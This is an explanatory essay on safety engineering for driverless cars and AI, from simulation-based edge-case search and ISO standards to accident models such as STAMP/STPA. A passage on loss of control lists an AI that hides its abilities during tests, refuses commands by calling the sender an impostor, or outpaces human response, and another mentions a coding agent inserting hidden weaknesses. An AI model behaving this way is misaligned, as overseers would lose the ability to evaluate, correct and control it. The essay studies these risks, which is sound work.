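A company facing a heavy tail of rare events needs protection against causes it has not identified. In his 2018 slides, Koopman proposes dividing the software into a "doer" and a "checker". The doer, which may contain machine learning, drives the car. The checker is simpler, conventional software that only triggers a safe response if the car is about to leave conditions known to be safe. The engineers need to prove only that the checker works, whatever the doer gets wrong. But the checker needs data on where people and vehicles are, and Koopman describes perception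 as uniquely difficult to assure. If the checker uses the doer's object detector, it will miss the same crouching worker that the doer misses.

Koopman also regards remote assistants as essential for safety in unfamiliar situations. He says the car must detect that it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene and have the time and controls to respond, and the company must keep the assistant's mistakes rare. The first condition is the least likely to hold for unknown unknowns, because the car will not request help when its model makes an error with high confidence.

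### Looking for area 3 in simulation

Engineers can also look for dangerous scenarios in simulation instead of waiting to encounter them on the road. A simulator can present a thousand rare situations in an afternoon without hurting anyone. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only things someone has thought of.

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a method in which experts decide which features of a scene could affect a car's perception, and data supply only the probabilities. If the experts leave out a feature, more data will not add it. The paper found that existing approaches did not help to identify new features, and proposed a method for discovering new triggering conditions.

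In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used language models to think up scenarios. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around the wall of a circular room in the right order, without hitting obstacles. The robot had learned the task in 15 million random layouts.

One language model proposed layouts for the tiles and obstacles, then revised them after a second model criticised them. The simulator ran each layout 50 times. If the robot completed the task in at most 45 of them, hit obstacles more than 24 times, or reached fewer than 75 per cent of the tiles on average, the program requested similar layouts. Otherwise, it requested layouts different from those it had tried recently. Everything ran on one laptop.

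Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed 82.0 per cent of runs in layouts from one random generator and 79.6 per cent in those from the other, but fewer in the language models' layouts. Several of the worst layouts had obstacles packed around the robot's starting point. In one, the robot hit obstacles 144 times in 50 runs. After the language models thinned out the obstacles, collisions fell to 89, but the number of runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15. The robot could not detect when it was boxed in, and either kept trying until time ran out or pushed an obstacle aside.

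This is the kind of discovery ISO 21448 calls for. The engineers can now describe the scenario, reproduce it and train the robot on it, so the scenario has moved from area 3 to area 2.

The comparison with random search is less convincing. The language models' layouts usually had the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles. The random generators averaged about five or seven obstacles and ten tiles. The robot may therefore have failed more often because the rooms were fuller and the task was longer. Random layouts with ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer test of whether the language models could predict what makes a robot fail.

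Koopman's objection also still applies in part, because the search cannot add elements that the simulator lacks. All the obstacles in this simulator stood still, so the search could not show how the robot responds to moving ones. It can, however, combine the simulator's existing elements in ways nobody had imagined, which is valuable because many dangerous scenarios consist of ordinary things. In an example from Koopman's 2026 article, a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign means something quite different from a road worker holding up a stop sign.

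More fundamentally, these results do not show how much of area 3 remains. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage. Engineers cannot apply the Good-Turing estimate directly, because it assumes that events occur as they would in use, whereas this search deliberately repeats layouts that cause failures. To convert the results into a risk, engineers would need to know how often each layout occurs in real rooms and how faithfully the simulator reproduces them.

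### ISO/PAS 8800 and learned components

A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Really Different with AI* that the document's definition of an AI model includes only models that human knowledge does not completely define. This includes neural networks but excludes programs that only follow rules written by their developers. The document covers the whole life of an AI component, including monitoring in use. According to Hodge and colleagues, it requires developers to generate artificial edge cases to expose gaps in the data and the model, but does not prescribe how.

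Nolte and colleagues identify a gap between the two documents. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already analysed the whole vehicle and written its safety requirements, but it does not explain how to connect that analysis to the performance of a particular model. Developers could therefore check a model thoroughly against an incomplete requirement, like the warehouse robot's.

Nolte and colleagues also argue that people blame AI for problems that come from driving in an open environment. A planner written entirely by hand would meet the same unforeseen situations. Learned components add their own difficulties, such as opaque reasoning and large changes in output after small changes in input, but replacing them would not eliminate the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3. Since nobody can eliminate uncertainty about an open environment, Nolte and colleagues want companies to monitor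 their vehicles in use, revise their assumptions and, in severe cases, take the whole fleet off the road until they have solved the problem.

### Proposals to redefine safety

Koopman and Widen think the problem starts with the definition of safety. ISO 21448 keeps ISO 26262's definition, the absence of unreasonable risk, and assumes that engineers can reach that state before they release a car. They may not be able to if there is a heavy tail of rare hazards. The American standard UL 4600 is closer to what Koopman and Widen want, because it allows for considerable uncertainty at release and requires companies to track safety indicators afterwards.

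They would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints throughout a system's life. One constraint would be low overall risk. Others could forbid a car from breaking traffic laws or shifting danger onto particular groups. In one of their hypothetical cases, driverless cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths, a result many people would not call safe. In another paper, they add that a car should avoid negligent driving and address ethical concerns.

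Constraints are useful for finding unknown causes because a company can count violations long before anyone dies. For example, Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, which showed that something was wrong even though there were no publicly reported injuries.

But people have to think of the constraints, just as they do the hazards. Cruise, for example, had no rule that kept its cars still after every collision with a person. Constraints can also conflict, as when a car must neither block an ambulance nor move while someone may be underneath it. Koopman and Widen accept that designers cannot assess every such risk before release, so they include feedback from use in their definition of safety engineering.

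## Chain models and systems models of accidents

Error, fault, failure, hazard and accident form a chain in which each step leads to the next. Engineers have long analysed accidents this way, but several safety researchers think it leads them to miss important causes, such as budget cuts that weaken every safeguard at once. Their alternatives, called systems models, explain accidents by how the whole system is organised.

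### Chains and layers

Leveson (2020), a critic of chain models, illustrates them in *Safety III* with an exploding tank. Moisture gets into a metal tank and corrodes it. The weakened metal bursts under the operating pressure, and flying fragments injure people or damage equipment. Each link has a possible safeguard. A drying agent would keep the moisture out, a stainless steel coating would prevent corrosion, a relief valve would limit the pressure, and a screen would stop the fragments.

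The chain has no natural beginning. An operator may have let the moisture in by opening a valve, but an engineer designed that valve and a manager approved the design. Investigators usually call the first link on their list the "root cause". Leveson considers this choice arbitrary, because investigators stop when they reach something easy to prevent or can't easily go back any further. They often stop at an operator. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen suggested that this is partly because it is hard to trace a chain back through a person. A confusing display may explain an operator's mistake, but it is a design feature, not an event, so it has no obvious place in the chain.

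Leveson gives the example of an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. The accident report listed four causes, all of them things the crew did or failed to do. One was that the crew did not go back to basic radio navigation when the automation became confusing. The report could equally have listed the confusing automation as the cause.

The psychologist James Reason proposed the Swiss cheese model in 1990. Each layer of defence is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are *active failures*, the unsafe acts of people close to the event. Others are *latent conditions*, weaknesses already present in the organisation or its defences. In the warehouse, the missing photographs would be a latent condition, and a supervisor looking away from her screen would be an active failure. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding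 AI Failures*, add that the holes move and change shape over time, so they will eventually line up however many slices there are.

Leveson regards this as the same chain drawn differently, with too much emphasis on human error. She also objects that both models assume safeguards fail independently. The chemical plant in Bhopal, India, had a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn it, a water curtain and a refrigeration unit. Multiplying their separate probabilities of failure would have made a major accident seem practically impossible, yet in 1984 a gas leak there killed many thousands of people. Demand for the product had fallen, and the company had cut costs by halving the operating and maintenance staff and switching off the refrigeration. The scrubber and flare tower were out of order for lack of maintenance.

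This is a strong argument against multiplying probabilities but a weaker one against Reason's picture, because a single decision to cut spending can put holes in every slice. However, the picture does not lead people to look for that decision.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable. He had studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise his theory, as do Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* The argument runs as follows:

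1. Small faults are common in any large system, and most are harmless on their own.
2. If a system has *complex interactions*, these faults can combine in ways nobody expected, while operators get only indirect or ambiguous information. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges contradicted each other.
3. If a system is *tightly coupled*, a problem in one part has large effects on others and spreads before people can make sense of it.
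4. No organisation can deal with both properties. Letting people on the spot make decisions loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and central control does the opposite.
5. A complex, tightly coupled system will therefore have a serious accident if people run it for long enough.

"Normal" here means that accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent. Suppose a type of reactor has, on average, one serious accident per 10,000 years of operation. One reactor running for 40 years has a 0.4 per cent chance of an accident, but 100 such reactors have a 33 per cent chance of at least one. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy describe, consider inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" because the wait for an accident may be far longer than the system's planned life. This argument is less reassuring for robotaxis, because a fleet of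 3,650 cars, about the size of Waymo's in spring 2026, completes ten car-years of operation every day.

The fourth step is the most disputed. *High-reliability organisations* run hazardous technology for long periods without major accidents. According to the organisational theorist Karl Weick, they prioritise safety, build in redundancy, train continuously, often in simulators, and let people on the spot make decisions. They avoid Perrow's dilemma by centralising goals and culture while decentralising decisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that such organisations investigate small irregularities instead of tolerating them, and use investigations to improve the system more than to blame individuals.

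Shrivastava and colleagues think that each theory describes a different period in an organisation's life. At first, people follow the procedures and can handle the system's complexity. Over the years, in a process called practical drift, they take shortcuts to save effort, and the parts of the organisation stop working closely together. This may cause no trouble until an emergency requires close coordination that people no longer know how to provide.

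Both theories are hard to refute. If a plant runs for 40 years without an accident, a supporter of Perrow can reply that 40 years was not long enough. Supporters of high-reliability theory can respond to an accident by saying that the organisation had already stopped being highly reliable, and Williams and Yampolskiy expect them to say so. To test the theories fairly, researchers would have to rate technologies and organisations in advance and then compare their accident rates. Major accidents are rare, so the researchers would have to wait decades or rely on near misses.

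### AI on Perrow's two axes

Bianchi and colleagues add AI to Perrow's diagram of technologies:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Most manufacturing | Rail transport |
| Complex interactions | Universities, AI in 2023 | Nuclear plants, future AI |

They rated AI as complex because nobody can tell directly what a large neural network will do with a new input. Early translation software worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each one, but now a single network does the whole job without those checkpoints. They rated AI in 2023 as loosely coupled because few systems passed one model's output to another, but they expected this to change.

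The second rating was doubtful even then. In Uber's test car, five years earlier, the label given to an object affected its predicted path, which determined within seconds whether the car braked. Bianchi and colleagues also expected no fatal risks from AI "any time soon", although that car had already killed Elaine Herzberg. By 2026, AI agents were running hundreds of commands in a row without a person's approval, so many current systems belong in the box for future AI. AI as a whole has no fixed place in the diagram, because coupling depends on what people connect a model to.

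Bianchi and colleagues add two properties. *Availability* means that almost anyone can obtain a powerful model, whereas few can build a reactor, so AI accidents can start in many more places. *Incompleteness* means that people deploy models once the models reach a certain accuracy, even though they may work poorly in other settings.

One suggested way to loosen the coupling is to make a system ask for confirmation before it acts. But this safeguard fails if the person answering is mistaken, as happened with Waymo's school-bus question.

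### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's alternative, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and uses feedback to keep it within limits called *safety constraints*. A thermostat controls room temperature this way. Most systems have several levels of control. For example, software controls a car, managers control the engineers who write the software, and regulators control the company.

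Every controller needs a *process model*, a representation of how the process works and what state it is in. For a person, this is a set of beliefs. Accidents often happen when the process model is wrong. When an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw, its computers registered that it was still in the air and kept the pilots from using reverse thrust to slow down. Leveson argues that no component failed, because the crew and the software both followed their instructions. Under ISO 21448, this would be a functional insufficiency.

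The AI cases show the same pattern. Cruise's software registered a side impact when the front of the car had hit the woman, and Anthropic's staff believed that a test environment had no internet connection.

STAMP also covers feedback loops among causes. In 2003 the Space Shuttle *Columbia* was lost after insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and damaged its heat shield. According to Leveson, successful launches had raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often. Safety work caused delays, so managers gave it less priority. The programme's purchasing power had also fallen by 40 per cent in a decade. As engineers found and fixed problems, people came to believe they had fixed the important ones, which made further cuts seem reasonable. The effects of the cuts took years to appear, and in the meantime the lack of accidents made them seem harmless.

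*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this approach to a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck trailer crossing the highway. Tesla's explanation, that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, describes one link in a chain of events. The NTSB found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system was not built to identify a truck crossing its path. Dobbe turns these findings into constraints on the design, which should prevent long inattention, and on the company, which should either make the car detect crossing trucks or restrict Autopilot to places where missing one could not be dangerous.

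Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, used 48 reports to reanalyse the Tempe crash and sorted its causes into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural risks. He noted that staff had no power to halt testing over a safety concern, and that new software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests. An investigator looking for a chain of events could easily leave out both facts, because neither is an event.

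Leveson accepts that people can describe any accident as a chain, and that a manager's decision can be one of its links. But she objects that analysts rarely include such links. Perrow thought some interactions would always take operators by surprise, but Leveson thinks engineers could predict many more of them with better methods.

### An analysis of a remote assistant

She proposes a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four steps. The following invented example applies them to a driverless car that has stopped near a school bus and queries a remote assistant about whether it may pass.

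The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured child or a patient who dies in a delayed ambulance. They then list the hazards, which are the states that could lead to those losses. For example, the car might be moving past a bus while children are crossing, or it might be blocking an ambulance.

**Control structure.** Next they draw a diagram of who controls what. The assistant controls the car's decision to pass, and the software controls the steering and brakes. The car's cameras provide feedback to both. The operating company controls the assistant through training, staffing and response-time targets. The bus driver controls the bus's lights and stop arm but has no link to the assistant.

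**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each control action, here the assistant's permission to pass, and ask how it could be unsafe in each of four ways:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to give it when the system needs it | The bus has left, but no permission arrives, and the car keeps blocking an ambulance |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The assistant gives permission while children are boarding |
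| It comes at the wrong time | The lights were off in the assistant's video, but they come on before her permission reaches the car |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The car treats one permission as valid until it has passed the bus, although the bus stops again |

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, they ask why each unsafe action might occur. Ordinary delays may make the assistant give permission too late. If the video takes half a second to reach her, she needs three seconds to decide, and her answer takes another half-second to arrive, the car acts on information that is four seconds old. She may also give permission wrongly because the company measures how fast she answers but not how often she is right. Its managers would then see good figures and think she was doing well, so their process model would be wrong too.

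The late permission is the most useful finding because it creates a hazard even though the assistant answers correctly and every part works. Testing her accuracy on still pictures would never reveal this hazard. The remedy is to add a constraint that permission expires after a second or two unless the car's own cameras confirm that the lights are off.

### Whether STPA finds more hazards

Leveson writes that evaluations have shown tools based on STAMP to be much more effective than older ones, but she developed STAMP herself and gives no figures. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert hidden weaknesses into software. He found that STPA could identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. A comparison with the guide-word analysis that engineers use with ISO 21448 would be a harder test.

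A convincing comparison would give several teams the same unfinished system and the same number of hours. Half would use STPA and half another structured method, and the researchers would later compare each team's list of hazards with those that appeared in use. Barrett and colleagues made no such comparison and do not claim that their approach is best. They also say that, as far as they know, no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard.

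STPA still depends on the analysts' imagination. For the warehouse robot, they would quickly list a failure to brake for a person, but to find the fault in the detector, someone would have to think of a person crouching. They would also miss the late permission if they assumed that the bus's lights would not change while the assistant answered.

The four steps also don't include a rule for when to stop looking for scenarios. One rough check is to have two teams list scenarios separately and estimate the total number from the overlap, as with the two databases of agent incidents. That estimate would probably also be too low, because both teams will tend to think of the same obvious scenarios.

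### Loss of control of AI systems

Barrett and colleagues use STPA to study how people could lose control of an AI system. They consider one simple loop in which people are the controller and the AI is part of the process they control. For each part of the loop, they list ways in which control could fail:

- The company depends on the AI's revenue and is unwilling to shut it down.
- A government relaxes its rules after a period without accidents that was only luck.
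- The AI acts faster than people can respond.
- People underestimate the AI because it concealed its abilities during tests.
- The AI refuses a command by claiming that the person who sent it is an impostor.

The list includes technical causes as well as political and commercial ones, which an analysis of the model alone would leave out. Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats. They found it easy to apply and many of its entries relevant. This is weak evidence, because they wrote the list themselves and had no real system to check their results against.

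Barrett and colleagues leave out groups of interacting agents, AI that improves itself and systems without a single controller. These omissions matter because some of the most serious fears about loss of control involve such systems. They also leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if nobody could design an effective control structure for such an AI, designers might at least learn from the analysis that they should not build it.

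### Known hazards and hindsight

Kroll and colleagues also draw on Leveson's work, but they reject questions about hypothetical future AI as a distraction. They argue that the hazards behind major disasters were usually well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. From past disasters they draw six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned:

| Lesson | Example from a disaster |
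|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risks | NASA lost sight of the temperatures at which *Challenger* could safely launch |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX |
| Constant haste uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut short the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which later sank |
| People suppress bad news | A Silicon Valley Bank stress test revealed the risk from rising interest rates, and the bank changed the model's assumptions |
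| Safe components do not make a safe system | At Chernobyl, parts that worked as intended interacted dangerously |
| Organisations push responsibility onto operators | The pilots took the blame for the crash of Air France flight 447 |

If Kroll and colleagues are right, few disasters come from causes that nobody knew. But their account of Chernobyl stresses unforeseen interactions, which fits Perrow's theory better. Their evidence is also vulnerable to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge past decisions by what people learned later. Dobbe describes how this bias leads investigators to ask what an operator did wrong instead of what made sense to do at the time. It can also make a warning look clearer than it was. Suppose a company's engineers raise 500 concerns a year, and one of those concerns precedes an accident. Investigators will find that one and wonder how managers could have ignored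 it, but the managers had 499 others to consider. To estimate how strong a sign of danger a warning was, researchers would also have to count the ignored warnings that no disaster followed.

Some warning signs were recognized at the time, not only in hindsight. An audit two years before the Bhopal disaster listed the deficiencies that led to it, but the company never corrected them. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department responded to a stress test by changing its model, so it must have noticed the result.

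Appointing an official critic may not be enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group knew the dissent was only a formality. They prefer commitments that managers make in advance. At large internet companies, for example, engineers and managers agree how much downtime they will tolerate, and postpone new features if a service exceeds the limit. Such a commitment also gives later investigators a dated record of what the organisation considered unacceptable before anything went wrong.

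### The case for chains

Engineers can test a chain explanation of an accident. If they say that one link was necessary, they can remove it and see whether the accident still happens. Uber did this when it ran the Tempe sensor data through revised software. Waymo's school-bus repair showed that the company's explanation was at best incomplete.

STAMP's general claim that accidents come from inadequate control is much harder to test, because after any accident it is obvious that control was inadequate. Leveson considers it a strength that STAMP includes every cause in the older models. But a model that can accommodate every cause can't be wrong about any particular accident. Its defenders can answer that STAMP helps people decide where to look, and that they can test the specific claims it leads to. For example, investigators could use budgets and staff records to check whether launch pressure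 at NASA reduced safety work.

Chain models also show where to interrupt an accident, as in the tank example. A company with a poor safety culture may need years to change it, but can fit a screen or change a braking limit much sooner.

Chain models do less well at predicting accidents in large systems. One analysis of component failures during the Space Shuttle's development identified 40,000 critical items. According to Leveson, it left out design errors and poor management decisions, including the causes that investigators later blamed for the loss of both *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Engineers therefore have good reason to search for hazards with a broader method such as STPA, even without firm evidence that it finds more, and then to state each suspected cause as a testable chain. In the remote-assistant example, they could delay the assistant's answers in a simulator and count how often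 the car sets off after the bus's lights have come on.
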